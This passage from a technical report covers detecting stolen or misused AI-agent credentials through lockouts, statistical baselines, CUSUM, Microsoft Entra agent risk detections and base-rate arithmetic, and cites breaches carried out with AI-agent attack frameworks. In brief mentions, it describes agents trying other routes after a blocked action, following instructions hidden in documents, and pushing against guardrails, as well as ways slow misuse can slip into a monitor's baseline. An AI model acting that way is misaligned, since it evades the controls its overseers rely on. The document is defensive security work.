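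NIST's cap has no time window, so a hundred failures have the same effect over a minute or a year, although the service should reset the count after a successful sign-in. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a widely used web security standard, sets a maximum of 100 failed attempts per hour on one account, which permits 72,000 in 30 days. Storm-0940 averaged about 460 failures per account in five days, or fewer than four an hour if they were evenly spread. OWASP's limit would not have stopped guessing at that pace, but NIST's cap would have, unless the users' own successful sign-ins kept resetting the count.

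By default, Microsoft Entra ID locks an account after 10 failed sign-in attempts, or 3 for US government customers. The first lockout lasts one minute and later ones last longer. Microsoft does not publish the rate of increase because doing so would make the lockouts easier to work around.

Neither NIST's cap nor Microsoft's lockout does much to protect agents. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the main volume of the guidelines, states that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to programming interfaces on a user's behalf. The 100-attempt cap applies only to the types of authenticator for which it is required, and Temoshok and colleagues do not require it for a service that verifies cryptographic keys. This is reasonable, because even the weakest permitted key has about 5 × 10³³ possible values. Microsoft describes its lockout as protection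 for users' passwords and does not mention service principals. The lockout would presumably apply to an agent that signs in with a person's username and password.

Both limits also count only failures, so a thief with a valid key would never set them off. GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the guidelines, expects that software agents acting for people will need a new set of controls.

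Some services set fixed limits on successful use by programs. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free security certificates to websites, limits how many it issues each week for each registered domain. The limit is meant to ensure fair use rather than catch thieves, but the domain is a good grouping key because an abuser would have to pay to register another one, whereas opening another account is free.

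For agents, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends per-user and per-tool limits on the number of calls, cost and tokens processed. Tokens here are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, not credentials or the units in a token bucket. The paper gives no numbers for the limits and does not test them.

Errico and colleagues note that GitHub's official MCP server offers agents more than 90 tools, some of which delete files while others only read proposed code changes. With a limit for each tool, a defender could allow an agent hundreds of reads an hour but only two deletions. They also warn that agents may respond to a blocked action by trying another route, so an overall limit for each user is still necessary. Even then, one request can set off actions across several services, and a count at the first service would rise by only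 one.

### Locking an agent out on purpose

The main objection to a hard limit on failed logins is that anyone who knows an account's name can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST security requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this risk of denial of service.

An agent's exposure to this attack depends on its type of credential. The identifier that goes with a client secret is not secret, so if a service locked accounts after enough wrong secrets, an attacker who knew the identifier could lock the agent out. A wrong API key often matches no account, so there is no account to lock. Agents can also lock themselves out. If an owner replaces a secret but forgets to update one copy of the agent, that copy might retry ten times a second and reach 100 failures in ten seconds. Microsoft's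 lockout avoids part of this problem for passwords by not counting repeats of the last three wrong ones.

One common remedy is to delay further attempts instead of disabling the account. Temoshok and colleagues suggest waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as failures accumulate. The owner may have to wait too, and anyone who keeps failing can prolong the delay. An hour's wait also completely blocks an agent that exists for only four minutes.

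Limiting each source address separately blocks the address that produces the failures without blocking the agent's own. However, an attacker with 50 addresses gets 50 allowances, and a block can also stop legitimate programs that share the blocked address.

A service can also treat known clients differently. Microsoft counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so that guesses from elsewhere are less likely to lock out the owner, though it does not guarantee that they won't. Okta, another identity provider, scores each request on features such as its address, location and client software, and counts suspicious requests separately so that they do not use up a customer's normal limit. Okta accepts that any automated detection will wrongly flag some legitimate requests. An agent that has just moved to a new cloud region could easily be flagged, and its requests would compete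 with the attacker's for the same allowance. A hijacked agent would still look familiar, so its requests would probably not be flagged.

Temoshok and colleagues also suggest a challenge that detects bots, which is no help when the legitimate user is a bot.

Locking an agent's account after failed attempts has little benefit if its key is long and random, because nobody is likely to guess the key. It makes more sense to send an alert about failures and reserve hard limits for successful requests, which an outsider cannot make without the credential. Someone who hijacks the agent could still exhaust its limit by planting an instruction that makes it repeat a pointless request, which would stop its real work.

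## Thresholds learned from an agent's own history

The owner of a new agent rarely knows what its limit should be. Forty sign-ins an hour could be generous for one agent and far too few for another. A check can instead use the agent's own records to estimate a baseline, which is the rate and pattern of use expected of a credential. The check can then act when the count rises well above the baseline, by a margin that depends on how much the count varies when nothing is wrong.

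### When sign-ins arrive independently

Suppose an agent signs in 20 times an hour on average, and each sign-in comes independently of the others. The hourly count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *n* sign-ins is

*P*(*n*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*n* / *n*!

Here λ is the mean, 20. Adding up the terms from *n* = 40 gives 0.000053, so the agent reaches 40 sign-ins in about 5 of every 100,000 hours.

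An organisation with 1,000 such agents checks 24,000 agent-hours a day. If the check acts on the fortieth sign-in, the organisation can expect 24,000 × 0.000053 = 1.3 false alarms a day, which one analyst could easily investigate. Small changes to the threshold change this number a lot. Acting on the forty-first sign-in cuts it to 0.6, while acting on the thirty-seventh raises it to 10.

These figures apply to fixed clock hours. A sliding log checks every 60-minute window, so it also flags chance clusters that cross an hour boundary. For the same agents and threshold, a standard approximation gives about 13 false alarms a day, ten times as many as with fixed hours. Raising the threshold to 43 or 44 brings the number back to about one a day.

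### When sign-ins come in bursts

Few agents are likely to be this regular, because a scheduler may start several jobs at once and a failing job may retry until it works. Suppose an agent runs two jobs an hour on average and each job makes ten sign-ins. The mean is still 20, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 200. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have a variance of 20, because its variance equals its mean.

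A common model for bursty counts is the negative binomial distribution, which behaves like a Poisson distribution whose mean changes from hour to hour. It has a second parameter, *r*, and a smaller *r* means burstier use:

variance = λ + λ²/*r*

With a mean of 20 and a variance of 200, *r* is 400/180, or about 2.2, and the chance of 40 or more sign-ins in an hour is 9.5%. The same 1,000 agents would cause about 2,300 false alarms a day, roughly 1,800 times the Poisson figure, even though their average sign-in rate is the same.

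| Threshold (sign-ins an hour) | False alarms a day, Poisson | False alarms a day, bursty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.3 | 2,300 |
| 60 | Almost none | 420 |
| 80 | Almost none | 69 |
| 100 | Almost none | 11 |
| 120 | Almost none | 1.6 |

Agents with the same mean and variance can still have different false alarm rates. The agent with ten sign-ins per job matches the negative binomial example in both, and it reaches 40 sign-ins whenever it runs four or more jobs in an hour. If the jobs arrive independently, that happens in 14% of hours, so 1,000 such agents would cause about 3,400 false alarms a day.

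A threshold therefore has to reflect the spread of the counts, and "twice the usual rate" is a poor rule for a bursty agent. Another common rule is to add three standard deviations to the mean. If the counts followed a bell curve, this rule would give about 32 false alarms a day for 1,000 agents. For the bursty agents in the table, the rule gives a threshold of 63 and about 320 false alarms a day.

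It makes more sense to start with the number of alarms the security team can investigate. If the team can handle ten a day and the agents run for 24,000 agent-hours a day, the threshold should be a count that a legitimate agent reaches in only about 0.04% of hours. That count is 37 for the Poisson agents and about 100 for the bursty ones. The share of alarms that turn out to be real depends on how rare misuse is.

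An agent's history is often too short to measure such a rare event directly. At 0.04%, the agent should reach the threshold about once in 2,400 hours, or 100 days. A month of records may contain no example, so the defender has to extrapolate from a model. Choosing the Poisson model for a bursty agent could produce nearly 300 times the expected number of alarms.

A high threshold also misses more misuse. At 120, the check would almost never flag a thief who tripled the agent's usual activity. A defender should try to find out what causes the bursts before raising the threshold that far.

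### Baselines by hour, by job and by peer

Many bursts follow a timetable. If each of the 1,000 agents averages 16 sign-ins an hour for 22 hours of the day and 64 an hour during two hours of scheduled work, the daily mean is 20 an hour and the variance is 196, almost the same as before. A single threshold of 40 would give a false alarm for nearly every agent in each busy hour, or about 2,000 a day.

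Suppose the check keeps a separate baseline for each hour of the day, and sign-ins within each hour follow a Poisson distribution. Thresholds of 34 for the quiet hours and 98 for the busy ones would cut false alarms to about 1.4 a day. The check would also be more sensitive in the 22 quiet hours, because the threshold would drop from 40 to 34.

Splitting a baseline into more parts leaves less history for each part. A baseline for every hour of the week has 168 parts, and four weeks of records give only four examples of each. Grouping similar hours, such as all weekday nights, gives each part more examples.

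The time doesn't predict jobs that start whenever work arrives, so the check can instead read the job's name from the scheduler and compare each run with earlier runs of the same job. An agent that signs in twice for a daily report and 50 times for a monthly one then has two ordinary baselines instead of one very uneven one. If the bursts come from retries, the defender could count jobs rather than sign-ins. For the agent with ten sign-ins per job, that count is Poisson with a mean of two. Retries would also need their own limit, because a thief's repeated attempts could otherwise be counted as a single job.

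Comparing agents that do the same job can explain unscheduled bursts of sign-ins. Suppose five agents share a queue of customer requests and each normally signs in 20 times an hour. In one busy hour, they sign in 52, 55, 58, 61 and 140 times. A threshold of 40, based on each agent's own history, raises five alarms. Comparing the agents with each other leaves one to investigate, because four are close to the median of 58 and the fifth signed in 2.4 times as often as the median. The median is safer than the mean here because the fifth agent raises the mean to 73.

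Peer comparison fails when the misuse affects every peer. An intruder who holds a blueprint's credential could use all the agents made from it, and the median would rise along with each agent's count. The comparison also requires the agents to do the same work. An agent that serves the largest customer will probably look abnormal every day.

Workloads also drift over the months, so a baseline has to keep up. A simple way to do this is an exponentially weighted moving average, which the check updates every hour:

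new baseline = 0.99 × old baseline + 0.01 × latest count

If an agent's normal rate rises from 20 to 30, a baseline with a weight of 0.01 takes about 69 hours to reach 25. A weight of 0.05 would shorten this to about 14 hours, but one busy night would then shift the baseline much more.

### CUSUM

An hourly threshold checks each hour separately. If an agent's sign-ins follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 20 an hour, and a thief's agent adds 10 an hour, the total averages 30 and reaches a threshold of 40 in fewer than one hour in 20. The alarm would take about 22 hours on average, even though the total would be above the agent's usual average in almost every one of those hours.

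CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up these small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The check keeps a score *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it after each hour:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is the hour's count and *k* is an allowance somewhat above the normal rate. The score *S* rises when *x* is above *k* and falls when *x* is below it, but never goes below zero, so a quiet week can't offset misuse the following week. The check raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

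To find *k*, the defender chooses a normal rate λ₀ and a higher rate λ₁ that would be worth catching. Each hour's count is evidence for one rate or the other. The logarithm of the ratio between the two Poisson probabilities measures its strength:

ln(*P*₁(*x*)/*P*₀(*x*)) = *x* × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Dividing this by ln(λ₁/λ₀) gives *x* − *k*, where

*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

The score is therefore a running total, in sign-ins, of the evidence for the higher rate. For rates of 20 and 30, *k* = 10/0.405 = 24.7.

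The threshold *h* controls how often false alarms occur. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the threshold, when the score is in units of log-likelihood. With *h* measured in sign-ins, this bound becomes (λ₁/λ₀)^*h*. For *h* = 25, the bound is 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000 hours, so 1,000 agents whose sign-ins follow a Poisson process would cause fewer than one false alarm a day on average.

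In the worked example below, the thief's agent starts at the beginning of hour 5.

| Hour | Sign-ins (*x*) | *x* − 24.7 | Score (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −6.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 15 | −9.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | +4.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 33 | +8.3 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 27 | +2.3 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 31 | +6.3 | 21.2 |
| 9 | 28 | +3.3 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 32 | +7.3 | 31.8 (alarm) |

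The alarm comes in the sixth hour of misuse, and no single hour has more than 33 sign-ins. At a mean of 30 sign-ins an hour, the score rises by about 5.3 an hour, so the alarm typically comes after five or six hours. The hourly threshold would take about four times as long, with slightly more false alarms. CUSUM is much slower to detect an increase smaller than the one it was set up to catch.

These results depend on the Poisson assumption. With *h* = 25, any hour with 50 or more sign-ins sets off the alarm by itself. The bursty agents with a variance of 200 reach 50 sign-ins in about 4% of hours, which means at least 1,000 false alarms a day for 1,000 agents.

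An hourly baseline solves this for agents that follow a timetable. The defender keeps the ratio λ₁/λ₀ at 1.5 and changes *k* with the hour. For the agents that make 16 sign-ins in quiet hours and 64 in busy ones, *k* is 19.7 and 78.9 respectively. The score carries over from hour to hour, *h* stays at 25, and Lorden's guarantee still holds.

### New agents and changed agents

A new agent has no history, but its mean hourly rate can be learned fairly quickly, even if its activity is bursty. For a bursty agent, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 after one day and about 1.1 after a week. Rare but legitimate peaks take much longer to learn. Three weeks of records might contain no month-end backlog, so the invoice agent's first backlog would look like an attack.

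Until a new agent has enough history of its own, the check can set its baseline partly from similar agents. Suppose similar agents average 20 sign-ins an hour and the new one averages 35 over its first 12 hours. If the check gives the similar agents' average the weight of 48 hours of data, the starting baseline is (48 × 20 + 12 × 35)/60 = 23 sign-ins an hour. The new agent's own history counts for more as it grows. For an agent that exists for only four minutes, the only useful baseline is the one shared by agents with the same blueprint or job.

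Borrowing a group's baseline for a new agent is risky if nobody knows what the agent is for. An intruder who can create agents could give one the same label as a busy group, and it would inherit that group's high baseline. The record of who created the agent and whether anybody approved it is better evidence of its legitimacy than its first few counts.

An established agent's behavior can also change suddenly when its owner gives it another task or replaces its language model. A different model might split the same job into more tool calls or retry more often after an error, which would increase the request count without any misuse. If the owner updates 50 agents together, a check on each agent's own past could raise 50 alarms while peer comparison raises none.

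An intruder using the blueprint's credential could produce the same pattern, but the deployment record helps distinguish an intrusion from an approved change. A defender can store the version of the model, instructions and tools with each baseline, and start a new baseline when the owner approves a new version. An increase across 50 agents with no recorded change deserves urgent attention.

### Misuse that becomes part of the baseline

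A baseline that adapts to legitimate growth can also adapt to misuse. Suppose an agent normally signs in 20 times an hour, a thief adds another 20, and the check raises an alarm at twice the baseline. With the moving average above, the threshold starts at 40, so the new total of about 40 sets off alarms in roughly half of the first few hours. The threshold rises to about 49 after a day and 73 after a week, so the alarms stop even though the misuse continues.

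Three weeks of misuse would raise the baseline to almost 40, the combined rate of the agent and the thief. An attacker used the model key stolen from METR for about that long, according to Biometric Update. If the thief was already active when learning began, the baseline would include the misuse from the first day and there might be no alarm.

One remedy is to leave any hour that sets off an alarm out of the average until somebody has reviewed it, but hours just below the threshold still get in. A stronger remedy is to keep a second baseline from a period that a person has checked, and to compare the moving average with it every week. CUSUM can use the reviewed baseline as λ₀, so that the normal rate doesn't rise with the misuse. Genuine growth will then also set off alarms until the owner approves a new baseline.

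### When a single use is the anomaly

For a credential that nobody should be using, the expected number of uses is zero. Rules based on a proportional increase don't work because twice zero is zero. Denning's interval timer, which measures the time between two events, works better. A check could raise an alarm at the first use of any key that has been idle for 60 days.

Such credentials seem to be common. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) gives figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned web request. Arrakis's customers may not be typical, but even half these percentages would leave many organisations with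 a large number of idle credentials.

Old keys often keep working as well. SC Media's commentary *Gemini hacked three companies* cites a finding by the secrets-detection company GitGuardian that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The commentary also describes a May 2026 security test in which Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. In two cases it used a working credential from a public code repository, so an agent can pick up a forgotten key without an attacker's help.

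A silent agent may still be in use. Help Net Security points out that some agents run only weekly, monthly or quarterly. If 1,000 agents each ran once a quarter, an alarm for any use after 60 days of silence would go off about 11 times a day. The defender needs a list of expected runs so the check can ignore those and act on the rest. For a key with no owner and no expected run, the threshold should be one use.

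In November 2026 an attacker used a key of this kind against Barracuda, a security company known for its email products. *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026) gives the company's own account. Barracuda had issued the cloud access key to an AI vendor for a project and did not retire it when the work ended. In October an attacker compromised the vendor's development environment and apparently found the key there.

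The attacker made the first call at 04:33 UTC on 1 November and within minutes began mapping what the key could reach. The key gave access to stored secrets, including credentials for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Over the next day, the attacker used each secret to reach another system, moving from the cloud accounts to a data analytics system, then a source-code token, then clusters of servers. The last recorded activity was at 23:31 on 2 November, by which time the attacker had reached about 10 cloud accounts.

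Kjoelen matches the attacker's methods to ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion. Barracuda says the key had not been retired but does not say it was unused, so the vendor's systems might still have called it occasionally. Still, the expected use after the project ended was zero, so an alarm on any use after the end date could have gone off at 04:33 without a learned rate of use.

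*Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Barracuda learned of the breach on 4 November, from the AI vendor and after one of its own engineers noticed unusual activity on their account. An alarm at the first call would have come about three days earlier. But if the alarm had been delayed by 48 hours, the longest delay Microsoft gives for its offline detections, it would have appeared five hours after the attacker's last recorded action.

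The simple rule also applied only to the first key. The other credentials the attacker collected may have been in daily use, and a first-use alarm would not go off for those.

An attacker can stop using a stolen credential and resume later. Cybersecurity360's *Intrusione CyberStrikeAI su AWS* describes an intrusion, investigated by Elastic, in which one server used eight stolen identities in Amazon's cloud. Elastic's rules raised 78 alerts over 16 days, 65 of them on the first day, 30 September 2026. There were no alerts between 2 and 16 October, and then the attacker came back. Elastic considered the pause more damaging to detection than the initial burst, because a fixed window doesn't cover two weeks.

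An hourly moving average with a weight of 0.01 would have kept only about 3% of the first day's effect by the time the attacker returned. A defender can avoid this by marking the credential as suspect until somebody investigates or replaces it, even if its activity drops. Microsoft Entra ID Protection does this for medium and high risk levels, which remain until somebody remediates or dismisses them. Low risk levels expire after six months.

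### Microsoft Entra ID Protection for agents

Microsoft has deployed a service that uses learned baselines. Its May 2026 documentation lists six agent risk detections, which Microsoft still labelled a preview in June.

| Detection | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources that it doesn't usually access |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
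| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach a resource without authorisation |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user already at risk |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches known attack patterns |

As Microsoft describes them, only the first two compare the agent with its own past. Each can catch misuse that the other misses. A hijacked agent that opens a new database at its usual pace might cause unfamiliar resource access but no spike, while a thief who repeats the agent's normal work many times could cause a spike but no unfamiliar access.

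All six are offline, whereas for human users Microsoft also has real-time detections, whose details appear in reports within 5 to 10 minutes.

The detections contribute to a risk level of low, medium or high, which reflects Microsoft's confidence that the account is compromised. Conditional Access, the part of Entra that grants or blocks access, can then act on that level. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* says that a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks high-risk agents, and that customers can add a policy to block medium-risk ones too. Without a policy, a compromised agent could keep its access even after being flagged.

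Entra evaluates the risk each time an agent requests a token, so even an offline detection can lead Entra to refuse later sign-ins. Agents with their own user accounts, which can have mailboxes and join meetings, need a separate policy because a policy for "all agent identities" does not cover them.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't give a false alarm rate for these detections or the share of attacks they catch. It also doesn't specify how large an increase counts as a spike or how much history the baseline needs. The deployment guide rates the effect on users as low and states that legitimate agents "are unaffected". That is hard to accept without figures, since a spike detector might flag an agent with an unusual but legitimate backlog. Microsoft itself provides a "confirm safe" button for false positives.

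That button also affects later detection. Both "confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" clear the risk, but only "confirm safe" makes the system avoid flagging similar activity. An analyst who wrongly confirms a thief's sign-ins as safe could cause the service to stop flagging them. When the evidence is unclear, dismissing the risk is safer than confirming the sign-ins as safe, and leaving the risk open until somebody has investigated is safer still.

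Customers can measure the false alarm rate themselves. Microsoft advises starting the blocking policy in report-only mode, in which Entra blocks nothing but records what the policy would have done. If 1,000 agents ran for 30 days and investigators traced 60 flags to legitimate work, the false alarm rate would be two a day. If there were no false alarms in that time, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 a day, provided the alarms are independent and the month was typical. This trial doesn't measure missed attacks. To estimate those, the customer would have to stage misuse with a test agent and see what the service flags.

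Microsoft plans to go beyond these detections with Dynamic Agent Risk, which is meant to assess agents continuously while they work. Abdo (2026) announced it on 19 October, along with other new protections for agents, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* lists the signals it is meant to combine, including the agent's identity, network and tool calls, and the sensitivity of the data the agent handles. Dynamic Agent Risk is also meant to check whether the agent's actions still fit the user's intentions and the company's rules.

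A system can restrict a risky agent without blocking it completely. *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes a companion feature that could let the agent continue reading data but stop it from writing, or require a person to approve important actions. If an expenses agent followed an instruction hidden in a document, the useful signal would be an action unrelated to expenses.

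## Telling a busy agent from a compromised one

A security team that gets ten alarms a day needs to know how many are likely to be real. The false alarm rate isn't enough to work this out, because the number also depends on how often misuse happens.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose misuse affects 1 agent-hour in 100,000. A check catches 90% of those hours and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Over 10 million agent-hours, this gives:

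- 100 hours of misuse, of which the check flags 90
- 9,999,900 legitimate hours, of which the check flags about 10,000

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms are real, or 0.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. With *M* for misuse, *N* for normal use and *A* for an alarm,

*P*(*M*|*A*) = *P*(*M*) × *P*(*A*|*M*) / [*P*(*M*) × *P*(*A*|*M*) + *P*(*N*) × *P*(*A*|*N*)]

= (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) = 0.0089

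An organisation with 1,000 agents would get 24 false alarms a day and a real one every four or five days. Its analysts would close about 111 false alarms for each real one and might well miss the real one.

Concluding from the 90% and the 0.1% that an alarm is probably real is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small computer network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 raises that share to 66%. If the detector then catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are still real.

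Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector far more than missed attacks do. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar places suggested that most people would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors with published test results at the time had false alarm rates at least ten times Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000. Those tests are now very old, but the arithmetic still applies.

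The table shows what would raise the share of real alarms in the agent example.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Catch 100% of misuse | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flag 0.01% of legitimate hours | 8% |
| Wrongly flag 0.001% of legitimate hours | 47% |
| Check agents with misuse in 1 hour in 1,000 | 47% |
| Require a second signal, present in 50% of misused hours and 1% of legitimate ones | 31% |

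The second signal could be access to a resource the agent has never used. Requiring both signals cuts false alarms from 24 a day to about one every four days, but it also halves the share of misuse the check catches. The calculation assumes the two signals are independent in legitimate use, but they often won't be, because an agent with an unusual job may make more requests and open new resources at the same time.

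A defender can also focus on credentials that are more likely to have been stolen. After the s1ngularity theft, for example, any credential stored on an affected machine warranted a much lower threshold than the rest.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", which wait for more evidence instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting suits misuse that lasts, and Axelsson accepted that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might affect far more than ten records. Requiring alarms in two consecutive hours would remove almost all independent false alarms. But a backlog that causes a false alarm at 14:00 will probably cause another at 15:00, and a fast attack could be over by then.

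The base rate of misuse is much higher at a website's public sign-in page. Cequence (2026), a company that sells bot detection, analyses about 60 billion interactions a month for its telecom customers and classifies 37% as malicious or abusive, though that figure depends on what it counts as abuse. If 37% of the agent-hours in the example were misuse, 99.8% of alarms would be real. An organisation therefore shouldn't copy a threshold from its public website to its own agents.

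### What vendors have measured

The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a large telecom carrier's websites. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports Cequence's finding that the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in, completed multifactor authentication, looked at bills and added devices to shopping carts. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of its transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier's sites kept accepting them under monitoring.

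Even if this growth was smooth, traffic rose more than fivefold each week, so a check that compared each week with the last would have raised an alarm every time.

The agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Cequence recognised it when a new browser version came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the share of the agent's traffic on that version went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as if one operator had updated a whole fleet. That was good evidence of automation, but it couldn't show whether the automation was harmless.

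The same report describes a credential-stuffing operation, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. Using the name of a widely used consumer agent, the operation made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in one October week. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. It averaged about 59,000 visits a day, less than twice as many as the legitimate agent made on its busiest days at the carrier. A limit of 50,000 a day would have separated the two that month, but perhaps not for long if the legitimate agent had kept growing.

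Most agent traffic is less sensitive than this. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries, Cequence found that 85% involved reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went further, for example by signing in or buying something.

The share of agent visits that involve action seems to be rising. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* gives later Cequence figures, in which established agents took action in 1.4% of visits in May and 13% in November. Visits involving action grew by 240%, but part of the rise in their share came from a 73% fall in read-only visits. Use also varies with the season. Purchases followed 3% of agent visits during early holiday deals, compared with 0.2% normally.

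Cequence has a commercial interest in all this. In June 2026 it launched Intent Graph, a product for distinguishing legitimate agents from hostile ones, as Help Net Security's *Cequence introduces behavioral bot detection and biometric verification without CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports. Other companies have published figures that point the same way:

- DataDome found that monthly AI bot traffic to login pages grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026).
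- Akamai recorded a surge in AI agent traffic on Black Friday 2025, to nearly 4 million requests across its US commerce customers.
- Akamai also found AI crawlers making more POST requests, which send data to a website. Zorz (2026), in *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking*, notes that the company didn't say what those requests did, so nobody can tell how many were sign-ins.

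These companies sell bot protection too, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Each relies on its own customers' traffic and its own method of classifying it, so their results can differ widely. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* gives DataDome's finding that nearly 2.4% of requests under the name PerplexityBot were fake. Cequence found that 63% of visits under the names of Perplexity's agents were probing for secrets such as keys and configuration files. The two figures cover different customers and probably different software, but the gap is so wide that neither is a good guide to another site's base rate.

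The largest problem is deciding what counts as an attack. Help Net Security reports that Cequence blocked 3.51 million "unauthorized" login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days. According to Harrell (2026) in *When AI Agents Become Bots*, a post on Cequence's own blog, the attempts came from an open-source library that let AI assistants and home automation systems log in for legitimate users and fetch those users' own data. The users had apparently approved this access, though the platform hadn't.

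Harrell argues that unapproved access at machine speed is a bot attack whatever its purpose. The platform had reasons to object, since it paid for the extra traffic and held sensitive health data. But a user whose assistant stopped working would call the block a false alarm. About 88% of the blocks came from a signal that the client had never opened a normal browser session. That signal separates browsers from other programs, so it doesn't distinguish a helpful assistant from one used by a thief.

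### Testing the signals on a stuck agent

A useful signal should distinguish fast misuse from a legitimate agent that is failing just as fast. Suppose one copy of the invoice agent retries an out-of-date secret every second. The table uses invented numbers to compare an hour of these retries with a credential-stuffing program and with a shopping assistant that signs in for thousands of customers.

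| In one hour | Stuck invoice agent | Credential stuffing | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in attempts | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Failed attempts | 3,600 | 3,580 | 180 |
| Accounts tried | 1 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Different wrong credentials | 1 | 3,580 | 170 |
| Requests after signing in | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |

The share of failed attempts easily distinguishes the shopping assistant, at 5%, from the attack, at more than 99%. It doesn't distinguish the stuck agent from the attack, because the stuck agent's share is 100%, slightly higher than the attacker's.

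The number of accounts tried per source works much better here, because the stuck agent tries only its own. However, the shopping assistant tries almost as many accounts as the attacker, since one company runs it for many customers from the same data centre. The defender therefore needs both the number of accounts and the failure rate. When a source tries many accounts, mostly failed sign-ins suggest credential stuffing, while mostly successful ones could come from a popular assistant.

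A stuck agent and an attacker guessing at a single account both show failures on only one account. Counting distinct wrong credentials separates them, because the attacker has to keep changing the guess while the agent repeats the same one. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, recommend counting only distinct failures when judging an IP address, because a badly configured client can keep sending one stored password. The service has to do this at sign-in, since it shouldn't log the passwords people submit.

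Repetition of one step is a less reliable sign of compromise. Cequence advises treating anything that only visits the sign-in page and always fails as abuse, whatever name it uses. This rule would have caught the marketplace operation, but it would also flag the stuck agent. The agent's history can correct the mistake, because it shows that the secret worked until the owner replaced it and that the failures began then. The service may still need to slow the agent down, but the owner should fix the configuration rather than start a security investigation.

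Repetition is more useful for recognising an agent that hasn't been compromised. The agent at the telecom carrier signed in and then looked at bills or filled a cart, which a program that only tests passwords would not do. But a thief with a working password might do the same.

The last signal is an error followed by a different attempt, as when the AI-driven attacker JADEPUFFER recovered from its failed login. The stuck agent never changes its request, so varied retries are good evidence against a simple loop. They are weaker evidence of an attack, because legitimate agents built on language models also try to correct their errors.

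When an agent retries a failed request, the kind of change it makes matters more than the fact that it made one. Suppose the invoice agent requests a file and gets an error. If it corrects the date in the file name and tries again, it is probably still doing its job. If it tries another account's credentials or requests the keys to the whole storage account, somebody should investigate, even after two or three attempts.

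This still doesn't show who is responsible. IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* quotes Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ, who says an attacker's agent might not look very different from an organisation's own agent pushing against its guardrails. Baker recommends looking at what happened before and after the attempted access. To stop the damage, the owner can revoke access to the storage keys before working out which kind of agent it is, because both should lose access. The distinction matters later, when the owner decides whether to replace a stolen credential or rewrite the agent's instructions.

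All four signals depend on failures, the range of accounts, or repetition. A thief whose stolen key works on the first attempt may show none of these signals, so catching that thief requires evidence that doesn't depend on an unusual rate of activity.

### Estimating the share of attacks without labels

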